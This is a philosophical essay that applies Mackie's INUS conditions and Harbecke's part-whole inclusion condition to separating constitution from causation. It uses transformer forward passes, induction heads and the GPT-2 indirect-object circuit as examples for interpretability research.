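# Telling constitution from causation by part-whole inclusion, with application to transformer forward passes

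## Background: two kinds of regularity and one forward pass

A component's activity can help constitute the behaviour of a larger system, meaning that it is part of that behaviour, or it can cause the behaviour. Philosophers of science have studied the difference between constitution and causation since the 1980s, mostly in cells and brains, and researchers who study the internals of language models now face it too. Suppose a researcher finds that one component of a model is active whenever the model completes a repeated phrase, and that the completions stop when she switches the component off. The activity regularly accompanies the behaviour, but she still has to determine whether it is part of completing the phrase or an earlier event that causes the completion.

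One way to tell whether an activity is part of a behaviour or a cause of it is to look at where and when the activity takes place. It can be part of the behaviour only if it falls within the space and time the behaviour takes up; otherwise it is at most a cause. This test works well enough for a hand and a light switch. It is much harder to apply to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, because the early steps of its computation are inside the process to be explained and also cause the later steps.

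The phenomenon is the behaviour of a whole system that someone wants to explain. A constituent is a part of that system whose activity helps make up the phenomenon. Many philosophers call the relation between the two "constitutive relevance", shortened here to "constitution".

### Explaining from before and from within

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, describe a girl, Anna, whose balloon pops while she is heating it with a hair dryer. The balloon popped because the dryer raised the temperature of the gas and the gas expanded. This is a causal, or "etiological", explanation, and the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, can help with it by giving the volume that follows from a given temperature and pressure. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated at all, because it only restates that fact in symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia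 of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the mean kinetic energy of the molecules goes up and together they strike the container with greater force. This second explanation is constitutive, because the gas's push on the rubber consists of the molecules' impacts and doesn't come after them.

Neuroscience has cases of both kinds. Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, give the release of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal from one nerve cell to the next, as a standard causal case. Calcium channels open, calcium flows into the cell, and a pore forms. Each of these steps precedes the release and helps produce it. Muscle contraction involves both kinds. A nerve signal triggers the contraction from outside, so it is a cause, while the mechanism inside the muscle constitutes the contraction.

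Their most useful example here is protein synthesis, where the same steps in the same cell seem to be both causes and constituents. Kaiser and Krickel reply that there are two phenomena to explain. The steps are causes if we are explaining why there is now a protein, and constituents if we are explaining what goes on while the cell synthesizes it. Whether a component counts as a cause or a constituent can therefore depend on what the investigator has chosen to explain, even if the component itself is unchanged.

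Kaiser and Krickel also state the usual contrast in terms of time, with a cause and its effect occurring at different times and a constituent occurring at the same time as what it constitutes. For a process with a beginning and an end, "at the same time" has to mean something like "during", since not every constituent lasts as long as the whole. An early constituent is then over before the late part of the phenomenon starts, so the contrast is compatible with the early constituent having caused the late part.

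### One logical form for causes and constituents

Regularity theories of causation rest on the idea that causes are regularly followed by their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), such theories lost ground after 1973, when the philosopher David Lewis proposed analysing causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. They matter here because philosophers have extended one of them to constitution.

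That theory is J. L. Mackie's. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed inflammable material nearby, and a well-placed sprinkler would have prevented it. Mackie thinks the experts mean roughly that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together guaranteed the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have guaranteed it alone. He calls the short circuit an INUS condition because it is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

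The formal version takes a little more care. Write A for the short circuit, B for the presence of inflammable material and C for the presence of a suitably placed sprinkler. Then "A and B and not-C" is a minimally sufficient condition of the fire, meaning a set of factors that together guarantee the outcome, none of which can drop out without the guarantee going with it. The stove and its accompanying circumstances make up another such set, and there will be more. Let X stand for whatever accompanies A in its own set (here "B and not-C"), and let Y stand for all the other minimally sufficient conditions, joined by "or". Mackie counts A as an INUS condition of P, the result, exactly when one can find an X and a Y such that

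"(A and X) or Y" is both necessary and sufficient for P, and neither A nor X guarantees P by itself.

The claim that A caused P on a particular occasion usually also requires that A and X were both present and that the rival conditions in Y that do not contain A were absent. For example, the experts check that nobody knocked over a stove.

"Necessary part" is slightly too strong, as Mackie admits. If some other factor K could have replaced A, then K and X together would also have been sufficient, so A was only non-redundant in its set. This difference arises in practice whenever a system has backup parts.

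The definition concerns only which factors guarantee which results, with no mention of time, place, or one thing producing another. Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, can therefore use the same condition to pick out the working parts of a mechanism. Suppose a structure with parts A, B, C and D has some capacity F, and that A, B and C, suitably organized, are enough for F on this occasion while D contributes nothing. Then A, B and C are the relevant components. For the eye's capacity to tell colours apart, the receptors of the retina are relevant, but waste products drifting through the eyeball are not. In Couch's spare-part case, a second kidney could take over the first one's work, but the first still counts as a component of the filtering it actually did.

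Couch denies that the resulting relation is causal. He argues that causes and effects are distinct events and that effects typically come later, whereas a mechanism and its capacity are present together, and the mechanism ensures the capacity in a stronger sense than a cause ensures its effect. These reasons are fair, but none of them comes from the INUS condition itself, which has the same form for a short circuit and a fire as for a receptor and an eye.

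Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt, in *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, make the same point with data. Their example is an invented mechanism in which every factor is either on or off. Two low-level factors, D and E, jointly cause a third, H. One level up sits a factor A, whose underlying mechanism consists of D, E and H. The part of the data that concerns these four factors looks like this:

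| D | E | H | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for H and A are identical. "D and E" is minimally sufficient both for H, which D and E cause, and for A, which they help constitute. Mierau and his co-authors gave the table for the lower two levels of the whole mechanism, along with an ordering of the factors, to two established programs for finding causal structure in on/off data. One program returned 32 candidate formulas and the other 160 candidate models, but none was a usable multi-level model. One of the 160 models lists "D and E" as equivalent to H and also to A, without distinguishing causation from constitution. The researchers' own program does separate the two relations, but only because the user specifies beforehand which level each factor belongs to. It then counts a formula as causal if all its factors are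 on one level, and as possibly constitutive if it leads from one level to the next one up.

So a regularity theory of constitution needs a further condition that brings in information on/off data lack. Level labels are one way to supply it. *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference* (Harbecke 2018) keeps the Mackie-style core and adds that the instances of the constituents and the phenomenon must be related as parts and wholes in space and time. The inclusion condition is the half of this addition that requires the constituents to lie inside the region of the phenomenon.

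The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the approach as a good start but leaves open whether it can handle individual mechanisms as well as types of mechanism. This question matters for language models, where researchers often want to explain what a model did on one particular prompt.

### What happens in a forward pass

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which predict what comes next in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and numbers their positions from the left. A forward pass is one run of the network from these tokens to a prediction. To produce a sentence, the model runs one forward pass after another, each time with the newest token added at the end.

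At every position the network maintains a vector, that is, a list of numbers, known as the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards but handy for illustration, the list has 768 entries. It starts out as a learned vector for the token, plus another for the position. Then come the layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds something to the list. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the update is

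$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads at that position and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP.

An attention head moves information between positions. For position $i$, it computes a weight for $i$ and each earlier position, takes a weighted average of information from the residual streams at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. It cannot read later positions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network within the network) reads and transforms only the stream at its own position, after the heads of the same layer have added their results.

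After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Two features of this design matter for constitution. The first is the order of computation. What a layer writes at position $j$ can affect what a later layer writes at position $i$ only if $j \le i$. Heads in the same layer all read the stream as the previous layer left it, so they cannot affect one another within one forward pass. A component is upstream of every later component it can affect, and those components are downstream of it.

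The other feature is that layers only add to the residual stream. After all 12 layers, the residual stream at a position is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, leaving aside some constant terms. An early head's output is therefore a term in the final sum, and it is also part of the input to every later layer.

A toy example shows both kinds of regularity. It has one layer, a residual stream of two numbers, and a vocabulary of two tokens whose logits are those two numbers. It omits the rescaling that real models apply to the stream at several points. The stream at the last position starts as (1, 0). An attention head adds (0, 2), which makes (1, 2). The MLP takes this as input and adds (−1, 1). The final stream is (0, 3), so the second token's logit is 3 higher than the first's, which gives the second token a probability of about 95 per cent.

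If we remove the head's output but hold the MLP's contribution fixed, the stream ends at (0, 1) and the lead shrinks to 1. In the actual network, though, the MLP would then read (1, 0) instead of (1, 2). If it adds nothing on that input, the stream ends at (1, 0) and the second token trails by 1. Removing the head therefore reduces the lead by 4, 2 because its own term is missing from the sum and 2 because the MLP's contribution changes. On these numbers, the head looks equally like a part of the prediction and a cause of it.

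The weights are the learned numbers that determine how heads and MLPs transform their inputs. They stay the same throughout the pass and from one prompt to the next. The prediction depends on them, but they don't change with the input, so they are standing conditions. Mackie calls the background against which one looks for a difference the causal field. He notes that someone who asks what causes influenza may be asking about human beings in general, or only about why some people exposed to the virus fall ill. In the second case, the virus is part of the causal field. Similarly, a researcher who asks why a trained model answered one prompt differently from another has usually put the weights in the causal field without saying so.

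### Circuits, ablation and patching

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, often look for circuits. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a circuit as a sub-network that comes close to reproducing the full model's performance on some narrow task. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 small supplies the right name at the end of sentences about one person giving something to another.

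A simpler example, which Saphra and Wiegreffe also use, is the induction head. Given the sequence A B A B A, a model can predict B by finding an earlier A and copying the token that followed it. In the usual account, this takes two heads in different layers. The upstream head acts at the position of an earlier B and writes into the residual stream there that the preceding token was an A. The downstream head acts at the final A, uses that information to attend to the earlier B, and raises B's logit. In this role, the upstream head writes nothing at the final position and contributes only through what the downstream head reads.

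Researchers test which components matter by intervening on them. In ablation, they replace a component's output during a forward pass with zero or an average value and see how the logits change. In patching, they run the model on two prompts, for instance one where B is the right continuation and one where it isn't, and copy a component's output from one run into the other. If the prediction shifts toward that of the run the output came from, the component carried information that made the difference. Patching is often more informative than ablation, because a zeroed output may put the later layers into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

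Both methods measure effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers intervene on internal components and infer their role from the downstream effect on the model's behaviour. A large effect is good evidence that a component is non-redundant in the INUS sense. A small effect is weaker evidence that it is redundant in that sense, because another component may have compensated, like the second kidney in Couch's example. But a large effect doesn't distinguish a part from an outside cause. Changing a word in the prompt can lower a logit just as much as ablating a head, yet most people would call the word an input to the behaviour and the head part of its mechanism.

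The field's vocabulary does not settle the matter either. In the strictest usage that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish, "mechanistic" refers to causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn some of a model's variables into others. An upstream head, a downstream head and everything between them all qualify. Some researchers also require a complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that, by this standard, the induction head is only one piece, and one must also explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern. Whether that recognition is part of the phenomenon depends on what the researcher set out to explain, which ablation cannot determine.

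### The decisions to take

Applying the inclusion condition to a forward pass requires four decisions, each of which depends on those before it.

1. Where does the phenomenon begin and end? "The model predicts B" may refer to the final logits alone, or to the whole run from the first token onward. On the first reading both induction heads fall outside the phenomenon and can only be causes of it.
2. In what space and time do the parts have their places? A head has weights stored in a chip's memory, and it also has a place in the grid of layers and positions. The two give different answers about what lies inside what, and a component may even occupy the same hardware as one that runs a moment later. There is a choice of parts as well. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and think it depends on the purpose whether heads or some more abstract units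 serve best.
3. How should one class the upstream parts? Once the phenomenon covers the whole run, the first induction head lies inside it and also causes what the second one does. The inclusion condition has to allow for this without turning every cause in the network into a constituent, or every early constituent into a mere cause.
4. How can one check the verdict? The condition may let in something that does no work for the phenomenon, or a standing condition such as a fixed weight, and it may shut out something that belongs. Ablation and patching help with some of these errors. It is also worth asking whether a rival criterion would have given the same answer, such as mutual manipulability, which looks for a part and a whole that one can each change by intervening on the other.

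## What the inclusion condition requires

The inclusion condition comes from a definition of constitution that Jens Harbecke published in 2010. His *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels* (2014) reworded part of the definition to remove an ambiguity, and his 2018 paper keeps the new wording almost unchanged. The definition applies to types, which are kinds of activity or state such as "a receptor is active". One particular event constitutes another only because they are instances of types related in that way.

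### The definition, clause by clause

Let φ be the candidate constituent, ψ the phenomenon, and $X_1$ whatever other types complete φ's set. Then φ constitutes ψ exactly when:

- (i) φ and $X_1$ together form a minimally sufficient condition of ψ.
- (ii) "φ and $X_1$" is one entry in a list of alternatives, "φ and $X_1$, or $X_2$, or … or $X_n$". Each entry is minimally sufficient for ψ, and the whole list is minimally necessary for ψ.
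- (iii) Whenever φ and $X_1$ occur together, (a) their instances are part of an instance of ψ, and (b) that instance of ψ is part of the fusion of their instances, which is the whole they make up together.

The first two clauses restate Mackie's condition, with slightly more detail about necessity. A list is minimally necessary if ψ never occurs without at least one of its entries and no entry is redundant. A set of factors that occurs only alongside another listed set is redundant, so it is left off the list even if it guarantees ψ.

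Place and time come in with clause (iii), where (a) is the inclusion condition and (b) is the covering clause. If $r$ stands for the region of space-time that an instance occupies on some occasion, the two halves require

$$r(\varphi) + r(X_1) \subseteq r(\psi) \quad \text{and} \quad r(\psi) \subseteq r(\varphi) + r(X_1)$$

where the plus sign joins two regions into one. So the phenomenon and its complete mechanism occupy exactly the same region each time, although a single constituent usually occupies much less of it.

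Leaving space aside, suppose a phenomenon lasts ten seconds. If φ is active from second 2 to second 5, it lies inside the phenomenon, and the other factors in its set must together cover the first two seconds and the last five. If the earliest of them starts at second 1, no listed part is active during the phenomenon's first second, so either the list lacks a constituent or the phenomenon really began at second 1. The covering clause can thus serve as a check that the mechanism is complete.

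Clause (iii)(a) applies to φ and $X_1$ jointly, so it fails if a companion factor in $X_1$ starts one second before the phenomenon. φ then can't count as a constituent by way of that set, even though φ itself stays within the region. A researcher can get around this by treating the early factor as background and calling the rest of the set sufficient *given* that background, much as Mackie puts some conditions in the causal field. This is often reasonable, but the definition doesn't determine which factors may be treated as background.

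Harbecke's paraphrases of clause (iii) are looser than the definition. They require the phenomenon to occur "(at least partially)" where and when its mechanisms do, and to occupy no less space and time than the complete mechanism. The first requirement is only for overlap and the second restates inclusion, so the paraphrases omit the covering clause. The definition is the better guide, because the conclusions about identity that Harbecke draws from it depend on both halves of clause (iii).

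### Regions as the only individuals

Philosophers who write about mechanisms usually describe objects and what they do, such as a receptor opening or a heart pumping. Harbecke instead treats regions of space-time as the only individuals, and types as sets of these regions. For example, he replaces "being activated", which describes a receptor, with "hosting an active receptor", which describes a region. He concedes that this language is non-standard, but argues that scientists are typically interested in kinds of events, for which regions and types are enough.

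Treating activities as regions of space and time also makes the part-whole clause much easier to state. A receptor is part of a rat in a familiar sense, but it is less clear in what sense a receptor's opening is part of the rat's learning. If both are regions, the opening is part of the learning when the learning's region contains the opening's region. Because regions extend in time as well as space, something that happens in the right place but at the wrong time does not satisfy the condition.

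Harbecke's logic of parts is classical extensional mereology. *Appendix. Formal Theories of Parthood* (Varzi 2014) sets out its axioms. Everything is part of itself, a part of a part is a part, and two things that are parts of each other are identical (antisymmetry). Two things overlap if they have a part in common. If y is not part of x, then y has a part that doesn't overlap x (strong supplementation). Any things have a fusion, however scattered they are.

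Clause (iii) uses most of these principles. Since any things have a fusion, the instances of φ and $X_1$ have one even if they are receptors in distant cells or attention heads in different layers. Strong supplementation makes the fusion unique, so "the fusion of their instances" refers to one thing. It also implies that if a constituent is smaller than the phenomenon, some part of the phenomenon lies wholly outside it, and the covering clause requires the rest of the mechanism to cover what is left.

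Antisymmetry means that two things that are parts of each other are identical. On any one occasion, (a) and (b) make the fused instances and the phenomenon's instance parts of each other, so they are a single region. The *types* may still differ, because ψ may come about through a different mechanism on another occasion. But if "φ and $X_1$" is the only entry on the list, the combined type and ψ share all their instances, and Harbecke concludes that they are the same type, provided the match is a matter of natural law. He takes this standard from the philosopher D. H. Mellor. David Lewis's stricter standard required the match to hold with metaphysical necessity, in every possible world. Harbecke objects that scientists have access only to the actual world and its laws, so on Lewis's standard they could never discover that two types are identical.

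Not everyone accepts antisymmetry. Cotnoir (2010), in *Anti-Symmetry and Non-Extensional Mereology*, constructs a formal theory of parts without it, and Blumson and Singh illustrate the idea with the United Kingdom and Great Britain, which could be distinct things, each part of the other. This is a serious possibility for countries, or for a statue and its clay. It has little appeal for regions, since it is hard to see how two regions could differ if each contained the other. Inferring identity from mutual inclusion is therefore fairly safe as long as the individuals are regions, but much less safe for someone who borrows the definition and applies it to objects and events.

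### Spatial memory in the rat

Harbecke's worked case is how rats learn their way around. In a standard test, the Morris water maze, the animal swims in a pool of cloudy liquid until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. Damage to the hippocampus, a region of the brain, impairs this learning, and so does selectively inhibiting NMDA receptors there. These receptors are channels through which charged particles enter a nerve cell. Harbecke arranges the accepted explanation as four types, each of which partly constitutes the next:

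- F: NMDA receptors are active at the synapses of certain cells in the hippocampus.
- G: Those cells undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of their synapses after rapid stimulation.
- H: The hippocampus generates a spatial map.
- I: The rat develops spatial memory.

In symbols,

$$(FX_1 \vee Y_1 \Rightarrow_c G) \wedge (GX_2 \vee Y_2 \Rightarrow_c H) \wedge (HX_3 \vee Y_3 \Rightarrow_c I)$$

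where the arrow means that all three clauses hold and each $Y$ stands for the alternative sets on that list, if there are any.

For the link from F to G, clause (i) means that receptor activation guarantees potentiation only in combination with other factors. At rest, magnesium ions block the receptors' channels. Strong stimulation drives the magnesium out, and calcium flows in and switches on enzymes that add new receptors to the receiving cell or make the existing ones more sensitive. $X_1$ contains whatever part of this process F does not already include. Researchers can identify the contents of $X_1$ gradually. If they identify two further factors, $F_1$ and $F_2$, they list these separately from $X_1$, which may eventually be empty.

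Clause (ii) allows potentiation to happen some other way. Harbecke cites experiments by Grover and Teyler, who found forms of potentiation without NMDA receptor activation in another part of the hippocampus. So $Y_1$ is not empty, and potentiation is not the same type as "F with $F_1$ and $F_2$". If there were no alternative, the two types would be identical.

Clause (iii) requires the regions that host the active receptors, together with the regions of everything in $X_1$, to lie inside the region that hosts the potentiation and to fill it. This is easy to accept for space but harder to apply to time. Suppose the receptors are open for one second and the synapses stay strong for the next three hours. (Harbecke gives "several hours" as the upper limit; the one second is for illustration.) If "potentiation" means the strengthened state, the receptors close before it starts, so F lies outside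 G and can only be a cause of it. If it means the whole process from the stimulation onwards, F lies inside G, but the constituents must then cover all three hours and include things such as the added receptors that keep the synapse sensitive. If it means only the *change* from weak to strong, F also lies inside G, and the constituents need only cover the time until the change is complete.

Harbecke introduces long-term potentiation as an enhancement *following* stimulation, which sounds like the strengthened state. In the figure he reprints from Craver's *Explaining the Brain*, neurons *induce* potentiation, which is closer to the change into that state. Whether the standard example of constitution in this literature satisfies the inclusion condition therefore depends on how the phenomenon is described, even when the biology is the same.

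The top of the hierarchy shows the same dependence in space. Where the clauses hold at every link, the regions add up:

$$r(I) = r(F) + r(X_1) + r(X_2) + r(X_3)$$

Harbecke's top type is the development of memory, and he remarks that it would be strange if this took place partly outside the rat. If it did, the covering clause would require the mechanism to include something outside the rat's body. The top level in Craver's figure, by contrast, is a mouse *navigating* the maze. Navigation occupies the moving legs and arguably some of the pool, so $X_3$ must be larger to cover them. Copying the list of neural constituents from memory development to navigation would leave much of the navigation uncovered.

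### The opposite demand on causes

A constituent must lie inside its phenomenon, but philosophers usually require a cause to be separate from its effect. Lewis makes this requirement precise by defining two events as distinct if they are not identical, neither is a proper part of the other, and they share no part. In his theory, one event depends causally on another if they are distinct and the later one would not have occurred without the earlier one. Causation is a chain of one or more such steps.

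The distinctness requirement blocks trivial cases. In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis imagines a public address system that someone turns up until it howls with feedback. If the howl had not occurred, the howl would not have occurred. The same is true of every event, so without the requirement every event would depend causally on itself.

However, distinctness applies only to the single steps. Lewis allows an event to cause itself through another, distinct event, as in stories about time travel. He also allows what he calls piecemeal causation. Each part of the howl except the first is caused by an earlier, distinct part, so there is ordinary causation inside the howl. We can say that the whole howl causes itself, but only in a derivative sense. Similarly, the action of raising an arm begins in the brain, and the arm's rising is its last part. An early part of the raising causes the rising,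 so we can say that the raising causes it. A forward pass has this structure too, if one counts the final logits as the last part of the prediction.

Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, calls it a platitude that causes and effects must be wholly distinct. But Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that few theories of causation explicitly forbid overlap between cause and effect, and that some philosophers allow an abnormal kind of causal dependence between things that overlap. Mackie's INUS condition doesn't forbid overlap either. So someone who infers that a thing doesn't cause a phenomenon because it is inside that phenomenon is usually relying on a premise that their theory of causation doesn't contain, and should state it explicitly.

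The table shows what each possible position allows under both requirements. In this example, the phenomenon lasts from second 2 to second 6, and everything happens in the same place.

| Candidate is active | Position | Lies inside the phenomenon? | Distinct from the phenomenon? | What it can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | full inclusion | yes | no | a constituent |
| 0 to 1 | no overlap | no | yes | a cause |
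| 1 to 3 | partial overlap | no | no | neither |
| 1 to 7 | contains the phenomenon | no | no | neither |

The last column lists only what remains possible. For example, a waste product drifting through the eye is inside the process of telling colours apart but doesn't constitute any of it, because it fails clause (i). The table also covers only causing the phenomenon *as a whole*, so a constituent active from second 3 to second 4 may well cause what happens in second 5.

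The two demands don't classify a component that is partly inside the phenomenon and partly outside it. This matters for transformers because researchers often treat several heads as one unit. A single head can't cross the boundary of a phenomenon that begins between two layers, but a unit with heads in several layers can. If the phenomenon begins at layer 5 and the unit runs from layer 3 to layer 6, the unit is neither a constituent nor a cause, however much the prediction depends on it.

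One remedy is to split the candidate at the boundary, so that the outer piece can be a cause and the inner piece a constituent. Classical mereology guarantees that both pieces exist. This works well for a group of heads, since each head has its own output and can be tested separately. It works less well for something that builds up gradually over four layers, because the definition requires a *type* to be non-redundant, and neither half of the build-up has to correspond to a type that does anything regular by itself.

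Another remedy is to relax inclusion to overlap, as Harbecke's "(at least partially)" would suggest. Every candidate then belongs to one category or the other. But a process could spend 99 per cent of its time elsewhere and still qualify, and we could no longer infer mutual parthood, or the identity that follows from it.

Cutting a straddling candidate at the boundary seems the best policy wherever the pieces are units one can test. One could also count the whole candidate as a cause in Lewis's derivative sense, as he does with the arm, because its early part causes the phenomenon's later parts. But an early constituent that lies entirely inside the phenomenon also causes later parts of it. If piecemeal causation is enough to make something a cause of the phenomenon, many constituents are causes too, and the table no longer separates constituents from causes.

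### Simultaneity, necessity and the timing of parts

Couch's account has no clause about regions. He assumes that the components are parts of some structure, and distinguishes constitution from causation by simultaneity and a necessity stronger than causal necessity.

Simultaneity fits capacities well, because a capacity is present together with the structure that has it. An eye has the capacity to tell colours apart even while its owner is asleep. Exercising that capacity, however, takes a sequence of steps. As Couch describes it, light enters through the pupil and reaches the receptors, molecules in the receptors react, and a signal leaves through the optic nerve. Similarly, a language model has the capacity to complete repeated phrases for as long as it has the right weights. But when it completes one, the upstream induction head finishes before the downstream head starts, so the whole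 active mechanism is never present at one moment. Here too, "at the same time" has to be read as "during", which is the temporal half of the inclusion condition.

The appeal to a stronger necessity is harder to assess. Couch doesn't commit to a particular account of it and requires only that some account fit his definition. An experimenter who observes that B always accompanies A can't tell from this whether A necessitates B metaphysically or only by natural law. In a forward pass, the criterion may even give the wrong answer, because the weights and the residual streams at every position after layer 3 fix the final logits by arithmetic alone. That looks stronger than any causal law, but nobody would conclude that the output of layer 3 constitutes everything the later layers do.

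Inclusion also gives the relation a direction, which the INUS condition doesn't. Couch accepts that the relevance relation between component and capacity is symmetrical on his account. Under the inclusion condition, when one region lies inside a larger one, the smaller region belongs to the part and the larger to the whole. The condition gives no direction if the two regions coincide.

Craver's 2007 account, the source of the mutual manipulability criterion, requires that X, the thing that acts, be part of S, the system whose behaviour is being explained. This part-whole clause concerns objects. Krickel restates it so that X's *activity* must be part of S's *activity*, and notes that the original requires less. She also finds it plausible to require that the two activities occur at the same time.

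The addition matters because a mouse's hippocampus is part of the mouse whatever the mouse is doing. Its activity during last night's sleep therefore satisfies Craver's clause as well as its activity in the water maze this morning, but only this morning's activity occurs during the navigation. Similarly, every head is part of a language model whenever the model runs, whether on this prompt or yesterday's, so a clause about objects can't exclude any of the model's components. Mutual manipulability would exclude many of the wrong candidates, but that exclusion wouldn't come from the part-whole clause.

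Later authors have mostly followed Krickel on this point. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, also reads Craver's clause as a relation between X and S. He quotes a definition that Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel proposed in 2020, which requires *instances* of the constituent's activity to be spatiotemporal parts of instances of the phenomenon. Craver has since revised his account. According to Baumgartner and Casini, he and two co-authors acknowledged in 2021 that the usual diagrams of mechanisms conflate two relations, the spatial inclusion of an object in a larger object and the temporal inclusion of a process in a longer process.

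### Whether thin parthood is enough

Most of these authors don't adopt a full theory of parts. Baumgartner and Casini say that mechanists simply assume a metaphysically thin notion, on which x is part of y if and only if x occupies a region of space-time contained in the region y occupies. They use this notion themselves in their No De-Coupling theory, a rival criterion that keeps the parthood requirement.

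The thin notion is enough to *apply* the inclusion condition, and it has the advantage of being checkable. We can tell whether one region contains another without further metaphysics. But the notion is weaker than it looks in at least two respects.

Mutual inclusion under the thin definition doesn't establish identity. When a toaster is on, a current flows through its wire and the wire heats up. Both processes occupy the same region, so by the thin definition each is part of the other. Classical mereology would make them a single thing, yet most people would say that they are two, and that the current causes the heating. Harbecke can reply that there is only one individual, the region, which belongs to two types. This answers the logical worry but doesn't settle whether the current helps constitute the heating or causes it, since inclusion holds in both directions and the requirement that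 cause and effect be distinct rules out causation in either. The same question arises for the residual stream, because every layer writes to the same list of numbers.

The other weakness concerns conditions that are present everywhere. Baumgartner and Casini discuss riding a bicycle, with pedalling as the input and movement as the output. The bottom bracket holds the spindle between the two pedal arms. Neither the bracket nor gravity responds to the pedalling, but the ride depends on both. One obvious reason to count the bracket as a constituent and exclude gravity is that the bracket is a proper part of the bicycle. But this is a fact about objects, and gravity acts throughout the region that the moving bicycle occupies, so a test based only on regions has no clear ground for excluding it. Minimal sufficiency won't exclude it either if the ride needs it. Craver's older clause handles this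 case better than the thin notion, and the safest requirement is probably that the component is part of the system and its activity falls within the time of the phenomenon.

Even the conjunction presupposes that the phenomenon has a definite region. The formal theories assume that there is always a fact of the matter about whether one thing is part of another, which Varzi lists as a simplifying assumption, and mechanists generally take such facts to be clear. They are clear enough for a bracket and a bicycle, but to decide what is part of "the model predicts B", somebody first has to specify when the predicting starts.

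## Deciding where the phenomenon begins and ends

We can reasonably place the start and end of a phenomenon at several points in a forward pass, and the choice can determine whether an attention head is a possible constituent or a cause. One example is a behaviour of GPT-2 small that researchers have mapped head by head.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". To get it right, the model has to pick the name that isn't the giver's.

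Their main measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts made from 15 templates. Softmax turns a logit difference of $d$ into a probability ratio of $e^d$, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3 per cent of the prompts.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names, let the change act only along chosen paths, and measured the effect on the logit difference. This gave them the heads that write the answer. They then looked for the heads that influence those, and kept working backwards until they had 26 heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.9 is head 9 of layer 9, with both counted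 from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | give the same signal, using the Previous Token Heads |
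| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final "to" | take over, to varying degrees, if the Name Movers are missing |

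These 26 heads produce 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when every other head is held at its average output. But Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart. They didn't analyse the MLPs in any detail, although removing the first layer's MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. They chose the eight backup heads with a cut-off they call arbitrary.

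Later work has mostly upheld the circuit's outline but narrowed what it explains. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, cite one group that found consistent versions of the circuit in Pythia models of different sizes, and another that traced circuits prompt by prompt and found several families of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found that on the worst prompts the circuit's output differs greatly from the full model's, even for inputs from the original task, such as those with romantic contexts. Wang and colleagues guessed that head 10.7 helps the model hedge, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) follows later research in treating it as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a token that earlier layers were about to copy.

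The details also vary from one trained model to the next. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced some heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on a second prompt that has a different right answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that switches the model to that other answer more than 90 per cent of the time. That set has three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture trained from different random seeds. Across ten training runs of a Pythia model, it ranges from one head to five, although all ten do the task with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy.

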